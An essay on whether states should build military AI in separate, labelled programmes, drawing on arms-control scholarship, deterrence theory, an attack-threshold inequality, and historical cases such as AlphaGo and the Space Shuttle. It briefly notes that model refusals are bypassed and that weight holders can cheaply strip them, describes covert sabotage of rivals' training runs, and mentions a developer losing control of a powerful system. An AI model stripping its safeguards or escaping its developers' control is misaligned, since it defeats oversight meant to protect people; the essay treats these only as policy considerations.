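# Whether Military AI Should Be Developed in Separate, Labelled Programmes

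## The proposal and the argument for it

Separate, labelled development is a proposal for lowering the risk of war over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A state that adopted it would build AI for destructive military use apart from the rest of its AI work, and would say openly which programme was which. Rivals could then see where the weapons work was and would have less reason to fear or attack the rest. Writers on arms control, deterrence and AI governance have argued for parts of this idea, often with other aims. The full argument is a reconstruction from those parts and should not be attributed to any single author.

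Suppose that analysts in one country are studying satellite images of a data centre in another. The site uses a lot of power and water and gives off a lot of heat. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) lists these as signs that an observer could use to infer that the operators are training a very large AI model. The analysts cannot tell from the images what the model is for. It may run a chatbot, help chemists look for new drugs, or find ways into the software of a foreign power grid, and one model may do all of these. If the analysts' government wrongly assumes that the model is a chatbot, it loses time that it may not get back, and if it wrongly assumes that the model is a cyberweapon, it may attack a commercial product.

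### What "military" means here

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. AI is an awkward case because general-purpose models (often called foundation models), which developers train on broad data, can do many kinds of task. In Hickey's examples, a model for medical diagnosis could help with triage on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. He borrows two measures from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's work on arms control. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. When integration is high, an inspector checking one thing is likely to see military secrets as well.

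The word "military" can refer to who uses a system or to what the system can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the first sense, defining military AI systems as those that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. This definition includes an army's payroll software but excludes a company's model that could help someone design a pathogen. A rival who fears attack will care more about destructive capability, meaning an AI system's ability to carry out attacks that cause large-scale harm, or to help design such attacks or the weapons for them. A state could move every soldier who uses AI into a labelled programme and still leave most of its destructive capability in civilian hands.

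### How developers make a model

Developers begin with pre-training, which is the expensive stage. They train a model on a vast amount of data, much of it from the internet, using a simple exercise such as predicting the next word of a sentence, until it has learned the general patterns in the data. Further training, usually called fine-tuning, needs far less data and makes the model more useful in general or better in a particular field. Hickey gives the example of a model that can recognise objects after pre-training and, after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data, can pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles.

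Developers also add restrictions, mainly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. The AI industry calls these restrictions safeguards, a word that in the nuclear field means inspection and accounting to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Hickey reports that GPT-4, a model from the US company OpenAI, could produce details about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards before its developers restricted it. Users still find ways around such restrictions. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, can remove the restrictions cheaply.

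The last stage is release. The public may use the model through an application such as ChatGPT, other companies may build products on it, or the developer may publish the weights for anyone to download. In practice the order of the stages is less strict, and developers often keep fine-tuning a model that is already in use.

Two features of this process make military AI hard to keep separate. Fine-tuning is cheap, so a state can adapt a civilian model for military use without repeating the expensive initial training. The model's weights also fit into fairly small files, so a state can copy them from a civilian site to a military one, leaving little for outsiders to notice.

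### Four kinds of separation, three strengths of label

A state can separate military AI work from other AI work by organisation, by law and budget, by computing site or by model.

Separation by organisation gives the work to a body of its own. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written from Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, proposes a dedicated AI organisation inside the national laboratories. Separation by law and budget puts the work under special rules and gives it its own funding. The US Department of Defense already has a security regime of this sort, the Special Access Program, for its most sensitive classified work. Separation by computing site gives the work its own computing facility. The same paper describes an "AI Factory for Defense Science" with enough computing power to run large numbers of AI agents on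 defence problems. Separation by model means using different models for military and civilian work. The model that steers a drone already differs from the one behind an office assistant, partly because a drone has little room for computing hardware and cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre.

A state can have some of these forms of separation without the others. An army might have its own AI office, budget and locked data centre, but run the same model there that a company sells to the public. A rival who saw only the organisation chart would conclude that the military and commercial work were separate, but comparing the weights would show that both used the same model.

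A label is a public statement or visible mark that identifies a programme, site or model as military or civilian. The weakest kind is a declaration, such as a government's announcement that a certain data centre trains only civilian models. A visible label is one that outsiders can observe for themselves, such as a distinct type of hardware for military systems. With an inspected label, the rival's own experts can look inside the programme, site or model. Hickey sketches one version, a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after the treaty under which states flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. States would examine one another's models with structured tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

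### The five premises

With these terms in place, the case for separate, labelled programmes comes down to five claims.

1. Rivals may act dangerously over an AI programme that they misread.
2. Outsiders could tell separated programmes apart.
3. A state can develop destructive capability apart from general AI.
4. Rivals would believe the label.
5. Separation does not add more danger than it removes.

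The opening claim is about misperception, a state's false belief about what a rival is building or intends. It builds on an old idea in international relations, the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe. Patell and Guest apply it to the United States. Some people expect powerful AI to give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting power to impose its will on all others. Patell and Guest think it quite unclear whether such an advantage is possible, but they worry that a rival might believe it is and launch a preventive attack to stop an opponent from gaining it. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, likewise holds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state.

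The labels would have to cover companies as well as ministries, because rival states may see a private company's AI as part of a government's power. When DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. The likelihood of an attack is disputed. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing currently expects a sudden, decisive shift in power, though he accepts that a change in perceptions could tempt either to act.

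Hickey uses a case from missile defence to argue that telling programmes apart would help. The Aegis system could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would have done badly against long-range ones. On his account, Vladimir Putin could support an American deployment of Aegis in 2009 because it posed little threat to Russia's own missiles and the United States could show that it was meant to counter Iran. The system's limits made the American intention clear. A general-purpose model has no such obvious limits, and separating programmes is an attempt to restore some.

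To develop destructive capability separately from general AI, a state would need a weapons programme with its own staff and models, which it can set up. It would also need to keep the civilian programme free of destructive capability, which is harder. Otherwise the civilian label would be false, even if applied honestly. Patell and Guest warn that the relevant abilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress, in which case a developer would have to find and suppress them. Even that might not be enough, since a model with no skill at weapons design could still speed up research whose results have military uses.

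A label must also be trusted, since even a true one is useless if nobody believes it. A state with hostile plans can make announcements as easily as a peaceful one, so scholars look for costly signals, which are acts that an insincere state would find too burdensome to copy. Patell and Guest observe that a suspicious government would have to satisfy itself both that the systems it knows of are harmless and that there are no others.

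The last claim is a comparison, because a label that reassures a rival about most of a country's data centres may alarm it about the few marked as military. The proposal is worth adopting only if the reassurance outweighs the alarm.

### The case against

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is the bluntest in denying that this separation is possible. It calls civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable" and describes them as the same technology in different settings. It contrasts AI with earlier objects of arms control. Civilian nuclear power runs on low-enriched uranium, while weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can tell civilian biology from a weapons programme with moderate effort. The paper argues that an agreement restricting only military AI research would fail at once, because every company would call its research civilian and nobody could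 check.

The drone is a counterexample to this as a claim about all AI, but the claim is much harder to dismiss for the large models that cause the most worry. Hickey thinks distinguishability varies a good deal between stages of development, and names scientific, engineering and military research as areas where civilian and military models are likely to be similar.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The paper divides it into commercial "low-AGI" and a "high-AGI" that states build for defence and intelligence, and it objects to the term "dual-use" for implying one shared technology with two applications. It argues that the two kinds differ in institutional origin, governance and strategic purpose. Those differences might make separation by organisation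 or by law easier to recognise, but they do not establish that the commercial system lacks destructive capability, which is what a rival would want to know.

Other objections accept that separation is possible but hold that it would hide the danger or increase it. Hickey notes that developers often test civilian applications openly, while armed forces usually test theirs in secret. Work that moves from civilian to military development may therefore disappear from public view. A dedicated programme also gives people a budget and a mission to look for new weapons. Generous and colleagues want their AI factory partly because they guess that adversaries are using AI to produce thousands of military breakthroughs, or soon will be. A foreign government that read about the factory could conclude the same about the United States.

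Labelling a programme may also alarm rivals. Patell and Guest suggest changing Special Access Programs to reassure them, but concede that the changes might reveal that new AI-derived weapons are on the way. This could speed up the competition or even provoke the attack the changes are supposed to prevent. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, since the changes would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was near.

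### Who proposes what

Vaynman and Volpe come closest to the whole proposal, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. According to the editors' summary, they argue that AI sits in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are intertwined and often work identically, so verification would require access to both military and economic secrets. They therefore want governments to stop trying to control AI as such and instead make its military applications recognisable. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would distinguish military systems from civilian ones by enforcing common standards, such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join: higher prices from government customers, access to markets that would otherwise exclude them, and state help with compliance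 costs. The scheme is mainly about labelling. It would reassure a rival only to the extent that the cartel could stop its members from running unmarked military systems, and the incentive to run them would be strongest for members with the most to hide.

Hickey states the logic of separation by model: if military models differ distinctly from those that serve the economy, the boundary becomes clear. He gives this argument little weight. Since developers are training ever more general models, he considers limits on weapons platforms more workable than limits on the models.

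*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that Mazarr's essay criticises, urges states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable use. It does so for a different purpose, because its scheme relies on the threat of sabotage to deter states from bidding for dominance. Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and back the promise with transparency, public assurances and above all resilience. He does not include separate military programmes among his measures. Another RAND work, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also gives priority to resilience, along with means of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

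Patell and Guest assume that secret weapons programmes may well exist and ask how to make them less frightening. They would bar AI-derived programmes from the "waived" status that limits reporting to a handful of members of Congress, and have the Department of Defense affirm that it would use the resulting weapons only in response to aggression. Generous and colleagues want a separate organisation and a separate computing site so that the United States can keep up with its adversaries, but they do not argue that either would reassure those adversaries.

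## How a misread AI programme could lead to attack or escalation

The case for separate programmes starts from the claim that a state that misreads a rival's AI work may attack, or may build weapons to answer a threat that does not exist. Political scientists have worked out how either could happen. In the two historical cases closest to AI, a Go-playing program and the American Space Shuttle, suspicion led to imitation rather than war.

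### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of how states that want only safety can end up threatening one another in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each has to protect itself, and a state that arms itself usually gains the means to hurt others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid coasts and cut off colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

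How sharply a state reacts depends on how much it would lose by trusting a rival that turned out to be hostile. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong neighbours and would already be in grave danger by the time their intentions were clear, so it reacted to small disturbances. Jervis finds a similar split in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought it would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Like those supporters, people who expect AI to give one state a lasting advantage think a government that waits for clear evidence may act too late.

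How severe the dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Together, these two conditions produce four cases.

| | Outsiders cannot tell attack from defence | Outsiders can tell attack from defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | "Doubly dangerous": states that want only safety arm in the same way as aggressors, and striking first pays | No security dilemma, but aggressors can still win; other states get some warning |
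| **Defence has the advantage** | A dilemma remains, but states can often protect themselves without endangering others | "Doubly stable": peaceful states can choose plainly defensive forces |

Separate programmes are meant to make weapons work easier to identify (moving AI from the left-hand column to the right), but they would not reduce an attacker's advantage (moving it from the top row to the bottom). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, see a strong attacker's advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which would put at least those uses of AI in the top row. For those uses, labels would give a peaceful state earlier warning of a rival's weapons work but would leave the weapons as dangerous as before.

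The table uses Jervis's distinction between attack and defence, whereas the labels would separate military work from civilian work. A military AI programme might only protect power stations from hackers, so a rival who knew which programme was military would still have to work out whether it was dangerous.

### War between well-informed states

Better information may not ease the security dilemma, even though uncertainty drives much of it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why. Powell starts with the puzzle of why wars happen at all, since war destroys things and there should therefore always be a peaceful bargain that leaves both sides better off than fighting.

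Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. They have equal chances of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each can expect 40 from fighting, which is half of the remaining 80, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each more than 40.

Now suppose both states know that one of them will soon be strong enough to win a war nine times out of ten. It could then expect 72 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, leaving its rival with 28 at most. The rival can expect 40 if it fights now. The rising state would promise it a permanent share of 45 to prevent an attack, but both know it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong. The declining state therefore attacks, even though both sides understand the situation correctly.

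For this to happen, the shift in power has to be large and rapid. If it is small or slow, the declining state has less to gain by acting at once. Many arguments about AI and war therefore depend on whether the technology will advance in a sudden jump.

More information can even make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. British leaders were unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went, so they made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they grew more confident that Hitler wanted more than they were willing to concede, and this growing certainty brought war closer.

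Misreading still matters. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to build up its forces. In their model, the threat of attack deters a build-up that rivals would be able to see, and peace holds. If rivals cannot see it, a state may be tempted to arm in secret, and others may attack on suspicion, sometimes hitting a state that was not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the US government justified largely by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. People still argue about how much those supposed programmes mattered to the decision to invade, but Iraq is about the best historical evidence that a misread programme can lead to an attack.

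### A threshold for attack

A simple inequality helps to show which part of the problem labels could affect. A state is tempted to attack a rival's AI programme when

**p × L > C**

Here p is the probability the state assigns to the programme being hostile, L is the loss it would suffer if it waited and the programme was hostile, and C is the loss it would suffer by attacking. The state loses C for certain if it attacks, and L with probability p if it waits. Patell and Guest derive a condition of the same form in an appendix to their paper.

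With L = 100 and C = 15, the threshold is 0.15. A government that sees a 30 per cent chance of hostility expects to lose 30 by waiting and 15 by attacking, so attacking looks like the better choice. If its estimate falls to 10 per cent, it expects to lose only 10 by waiting and has reason to wait.

Separation affects p but has little effect on L, which depends mainly on how much power advanced AI would give its owner. A government that feared for its survival might put L at 1,000. The threshold would then fall to 0.015, and a label would have to be extraordinarily convincing to bring suspicion below that. Separation also has little effect on C. If an attack risked nuclear retaliation, C might be 80 and the threshold 0.80 (with L back at 100), so the government would probably hold back with or without a label. Labels make the most difference when a rival's suspicion is already fairly close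 to its threshold.

The inequality also assumes that an attack would succeed. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the programme, the attacker would bear the harm of attacking and might still suffer the loss as well. The threshold would then double from 0.15 to 0.30.

A rival's suspicion need not be high to begin with. Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary might doubt:

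- whether AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage
- whether the United States is on course to acquire one
- whether the United States would want to use it to threaten the adversary's survival

The worst outcome requires all three. If an adversary gives each an even chance, assuming the ones before it are true, p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, which is just under the threshold of 0.15. At 60 per cent each, p is about 0.22, which is above it. A modest change in what leaders believe could therefore be enough to cross the threshold. A label might reassure an adversary about how the United States intends to use its AI, but the adversary would learn almost nothing from it about whether a decisive advantage is possible.

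Even if a rival completely trusted the present government, that might not be enough. Leaders change, and Patell and Guest point out that a restrained government may become aggressive as overwhelming power comes within reach. If the rival saw a 20 per cent chance of that, p would stay above 0.15 even if it believed the label on every data centre.

### How likely is an attack?

Hendrycks and colleagues think the temptation to attack already shapes relations between the leading AI powers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, which should deter it from trying. The rivals would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making a training run quietly fail.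 If that did not work, they could turn to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then to missile strikes, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

The precedents cited for preventive attack come from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. These cases are evidence that serious people contemplate preventive attack, but they also suggest that governments tend to draw back from it.

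Under MAIM, a project is at risk if any rival believes, even mistakenly, that it poses an unacceptable danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to open their projects to inspection, so that rivals do not sabotage data centres that only run consumer services.

Researchers at RAND have been the scheme's main critics. They first responded in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Mazarr has since restated their objections. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that no obvious threshold would show when to strike. Under the doctrine, they warn, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging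 on paranoia", which would make misperception more likely.

The objection about targets applies more strongly to a campaign of missile strikes than to covert sabotage, which might need only one well-placed insider. Poor intelligence gives a cautious government a reason not to attack, but it may lead a frightened one to attack the wrong target.

Mazarr also doubts that power will shift suddenly enough to tempt anyone to attack. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at most mental work, to arrive through many small steps and to be uneven across fields. Many of its advantages would take years to produce tangible results, because people would still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. In Powell's terms, the shift would be too slow to make attack worthwhile. This forecast depends on technology as well as politics, and it would fail if AI began to improve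 itself much faster than people could improve it.

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) tried to judge the likelihood of preventive attack more systematically in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed factors that create pressure for preventive action and applied the list to three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from gaining one. If they are right, the state that is catching up may most need a believable civilian label, because the leader would be the more likely attacker.

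The newsletter Import AI concluded from this work that if the danger depends on leaders believing in powerful AI, explaining the technology to them could make an attack more likely. It did not treat this as a decisive reason to keep leaders uninformed, but the possibility suggests that transparency may not always reduce risk.

Others disagree about how large the danger is, and their reasons correspond to terms in the inequality. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems of the kind Powell describes create a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a reason to think L is smaller than many people fear. Even a superintelligent system would struggle to disable a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. States can disconnect nuclear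 command systems from outside networks, and an attack with swarms of tiny drones would probably miss some launchers, leaving perhaps dozens of usable warheads. A state that could still retaliate would have less reason to panic about falling behind.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues include quiet sabotage, while Burdette and Demelash's estimate is about war. Both could be right if covert sabotage is common and war is rare. The distinction matters for labels because sabotage that the victim cannot trace has few consequences for the attacker. If C is 2 instead of 15, the threshold falls from 0.15 to 0.02, and a rival might interfere with a civilian project on very slight suspicion. Labels might help to prevent a war but do little to discourage sabotage of this kind.

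### How the Chinese military read AlphaGo

The reaction of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) to AlphaGo is some direct evidence of how a military interprets a rival's civilian AI. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that could only play Go, defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes high-level seminars that the PLA held on the result. PLA strategists took the win as a demonstration that AI could handle the kind of complex analysis that commanders do in war. Some expected fighting to become too fast for human decisions, so that keeping people in control might become a disadvantage.

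Xiao (2025), in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, analysed more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and found that the PLA's output of papers on military AI rose significantly after AlphaGo's release. Xiao calls this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The analysis used synthetic control, a statistical technique that estimates what would have happened without an event by combining cases that the event did not affect.

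This is good evidence that a company's product can stimulate military research in another country, but weaker evidence of misperception. DeepMind was based in London, so Chinese researchers were at least simplifying when they treated its work as American state power. But the PLA was not obviously wrong to think that the methods behind AlphaGo would have military uses, and Kania also expected people to apply them to new problems. Chinese strategists already knew that AlphaGo was a civilian program built to play a game, so they would have learned nothing new from a civilian label. Publications also measure only interest, since a military can write many papers about weapons it never builds.

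This interest continued in January 2025, when the PLA's newspaper gave a full page to an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on how artificial general intelligence would change war. The article later appeared in English as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026). Such interest is compatible with Mazarr's impression that Beijing does not yet expect power to shift suddenly.

### The Space Shuttle and Buran

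The Space Shuttle is a clearer case of a government inferring a weapon from a programme that did not make sense to it. NASA, the American civilian space agency, ran the Shuttle and promoted it as a cheap, reusable way of reaching orbit. NASA needed the Air Force as a customer to justify the programme, so the same vehicle would fly civilian and military missions, and the Air Force's requirements shaped its design. The cargo bay had room for large reconnaissance satellites. The wings let the craft glide far to either side of its path, so in principle it could take off from California, orbit once over the poles and land back there.

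The economics of the American Space Shuttle puzzled Soviet analysts. Early plans called for as many as 60 flights a year. Yuri Mozzhorin, who directed the Soviet space industry's main research institute, later recalled that this looked odd. American rockets were then putting less than 150 tonnes a year into orbit. The Shuttle would carry about twelve times as much and could bring back more than 800 tonnes a year, although almost nothing in orbit needed to be returned. His institute's studies found that the Shuttle would not make launches cheaper. He concluded that it had a military purpose and suspected that the Americans wanted to test laser and beam weapons in space.

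Other Soviet researchers, in a study at the Institute of Applied Mathematics led by Mstislav Keldysh, examined whether a Shuttle could dip into the atmosphere on its way past Moscow, release a nuclear weapon and fly on.

In February 1976 the Soviet government ordered a reusable spacecraft of its own, which became Buran. It closely resembled the US Space Shuttle, partly because Soviet officials wanted to match whatever the Americans could do, though they were unsure what that would be. Buran flew in space once, without a crew, in November 1988. The programme ran out of money and support after the Soviet Union collapsed.

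Historians generally accept that fear of the Shuttle's military uses was a major reason for building Buran. Prestige and rivalry between design bureaus also played a part. The popular story that the Moscow bombing study persuaded the Soviet leadership to act is much less certain. Soviet engineers and officials had been discussing reusable spacecraft for years, and the study dates from 1976, the same year as the decree, so it can hardly have started the process. Much of the evidence about Soviet motives also comes from memoirs and interviews recorded long afterwards.

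The Soviet analysts were right that the Shuttle made little economic sense. It never flew more than nine times in a year and never became cheap. They were also right that it would have military uses, and it later flew about ten missions for the US Department of Defense. But they mistook an unrealistic forecast for cover for a secret plan. Governments could make the same mistake about AI if companies spend far more on data centres than any visible business seems to justify.

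Separate civilian and military vehicles might have reduced Soviet suspicion, because a purely civilian Shuttle would not have needed wings designed for military missions. But NASA had brought in the Air Force because it could not easily justify the vehicle alone. AI developers and armed forces have a similar incentive to share the cost of large models. The Soviet case also led only to expensive imitation, which is the milder of the dangers that separation is supposed to prevent.

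### Programmes that rivals read correctly

Labels correct false beliefs, but rivals may also fear an AI programme that they understand correctly. Jervis describes Britain's objection that the German fleet could only be an offensive weapon aimed at it, and he judges that Germany's navy was indeed an anti-British instrument. Clearer information about the fleet would therefore not have reassured Britain.

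A rival may fear an AI programme even if it is civilian. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI that can do the work of skilled people to become a source of economic strength, and argue that great powers will not accept a large disadvantage in it. They also worry that a developer might lose control of a very powerful system, which would endanger other countries even if the developer was a civilian company with good intentions. In both cases a rival could know exactly what the programme was for and still want to stop it. The rival would face the loss L in the inequality whether or not the programme was hostile, so reassurance about its purpose would not help.

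Powell's argument raises the same difficulty. If a civilian programme is about to make one state much stronger, its rival will want to know what that state will do with its strength in ten years, but a label describes only what the programme is doing now. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state does not solve this problem by reducing its own future power. States have sometimes done so by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. The equivalent for AI would be to limit how capable a system becomes, or to share it so that no state gains a large lead. Even complete separation and honest labelling would not require a state to do either.

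## Whether outsiders can tell military AI from civilian AI

A label is useful to a rival only if the rival can check, at least roughly, that programmes with different labels are different. A battleship is easy to tell from a container ship, but some technologies look the same in military and civilian use, even to experts. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined how the ease of telling military from civilian uses has affected arms control since the industrial revolution, and they expect AI to be among the hardest cases. Researchers have since proposed ways of inspecting AI that could make the distinction easier to check for large data centres, though they would help much less with weapons.

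### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge how easily outsiders can tell a military technology from a civilian one. The first is its physical properties. A warship's guns and armour are visible from a distance, while the microbes in a biological weapon are invisible to the naked eye and may also have peaceful uses. The second is how it is developed, since some weapons need their own equipment and others come off the same production line as civilian goods. The third is how it is deployed, which can reveal a weapon's purpose even if the machine looks ordinary, as when a state puts a rocket in an underground silo. The fourth is how quickly a civilian product can be turned into a weapon, which determines how long other states have to notice.

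They judge how integrated a technology is by its pervasiveness (the range of jobs it does in the armed forces and the economy) and its marginal cost (the cost of making and fielding one more unit). Small drones score high on integration because commercial competition made them cheap and people found many uses for them. Nuclear technology scores low because it is expensive, does only a few jobs and is usually kept separate from other technologies.

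Low distinguishability creates a detection problem. If a weapons plant looks like any other plant, other states need better spies or more intrusive inspections to catch a violation. High integration creates a disclosure problem, because inspectors see more than they came to check. Suppose two states agree to ban armed drones and to let each other inspect their civilian drone factories. The inspectors could also learn how many military drones of every kind the other state could build in a war, and they might pick up the design of a valuable commercial power system. States can often manage one of these problems, but when they face both, each extra inspection that helps catch cheating also gives away more secrets.

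### Arms control over 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or to carry weapons, from machine guns to hacking tools. They checked their list of 24 against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed so much that they appear twice, which makes 29 cases. Vaynman and Volpe wrote case studies, rated each technology high or low on both measures, and looked at whether states had reached agreements, what inspections those agreements included and what negotiators had said about secrecy.

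| Combination | Cases | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970 | Agreements, with little difficulty over information |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections where necessary |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 16 | Warships | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
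| Hard to tell apart, many uses | 5 | Space technology from 1970 | Almost no agreements (the "dead zone") |

The case of long-range rockets is the most encouraging for separate programmes. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme was using the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space launchers had become larger, still ran on liquid fuel and flew from well-known open pads, while missiles had moved into hardened silos. American intelligence could now distinguish them, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Other scholars attribute more of this improvement to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed it to differences between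 the rockets themselves.

Space launchers and missiles diverged because carrying heavy loads into orbit and surviving a nuclear attack required different designs. Neither government had separated them to reassure the other.

Military and civilian space technology became harder to tell apart over time. Early satellites did a few recognisable jobs, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers held three unsuccessful rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle in a ban. The Americans insisted that it would never serve as an anti-satellite weapon, but they could not find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might in principle settle what a satellite was for, but would reveal too much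 about American forces and commercial uses of space.

The dead zone also includes cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and post-1953 biotechnology. The only agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

Five cases are a small sample, and rating them takes considerable judgement. Vaynman and Volpe weigh the attributes differently for each technology and reduce them to "high" or "low", so another researcher might sort some cases differently. They also knew which negotiations had failed when they assigned the ratings. For example, they divide the history of space technology at 1970, which puts the successful Outer Space Treaty of 1967 in one period and the failed talks in another. Intelligence reports from the time support that division, but the end of détente could also explain some of the failures. Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics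 matters and claim only that technology has an effect of its own.

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. The study left out components, production methods and technologies that merely improve weapons, and much of AI would fall into those groups. It did briefly rate some of the excluded technologies, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, and found that both are widely used and that their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. But the lack of treaties on these is weak evidence for the theory, since governments have hardly ever wanted to limit them. The claim that AI belongs in the dead zone is therefore a plausible prediction from the theory.

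For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements that limit behaviour rather than capabilities. A state can see whether another has attacked its satellites without knowing what every spacecraft can do. But it discovers a violation only after the damage is done, so such an agreement would do little to reassure a government that expects AI to let a rival win in a single stroke.

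### Where AI programmes might look different

Hickey, who wrote his paper at OpenAI, looks for signs of military purpose in four parts of an AI programme: its inputs, the model's capabilities, the system's uses and how its owners deploy it. He bases his ratings on argument rather than measurement, but they show where an outsider would have the best chance of telling military AI from civilian AI.

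The inputs to an AI system reveal the least about whether it is military. Hickey rates the distinguishability of algorithms as very low, data as low and computing power as low to medium. Advanced chips are used in phones, games and finance as well as AI. Battlefield equipment often needs durability more than speed and can use older chips, so a large order for rugged hardware might suggest a military purpose. But a weapons laboratory could buy the same chips as a university. Data is more informative at the fine-tuning stage. An inspector who found thousands of labelled pictures of missile launchers in a small fine-tuning set would have a fair idea of its purpose.

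Capabilities become harder to sort into military and civilian as models become more general. Skill at long-term planning, for example, is useful to both an army and a haulage company. Developers also discover much of what a model can do only by testing it, whereas an engineer can state a missile's range. Even an honest government might therefore be unable to tell a rival exactly what it had built.

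Hickey rates military and civilian hardware as highly distinguishable at the level of use, and software as moderately distinguishable. He says AI makes forged documents and images cheaper to produce, but also helps analysts combine satellite pictures, radio signals and other sensor data, so a state hiding a programme might have to falsify all of them consistently. He does not know which effect will be larger.

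On deployment, Hickey asks how far civilian progress spills over into military power. If civilian capability rises by x per cent and military capability rises by y per cent as a result, the ratio y/x measures the spillover. If civilian capability rose by 20 per cent, a resulting military gain of 2 per cent would give a ratio of 0.1, and a gain of 18 per cent would give 0.9. Hickey treats a ratio near 1 as a sign that outsiders cannot tell the two sectors apart. The ratio is hard to use in practice because there is no common scale for the two kinds of capability. Interpreting it this way also confuses recognising a programme with fearing it, since a rival may fear a programme that it knows to be civilian.

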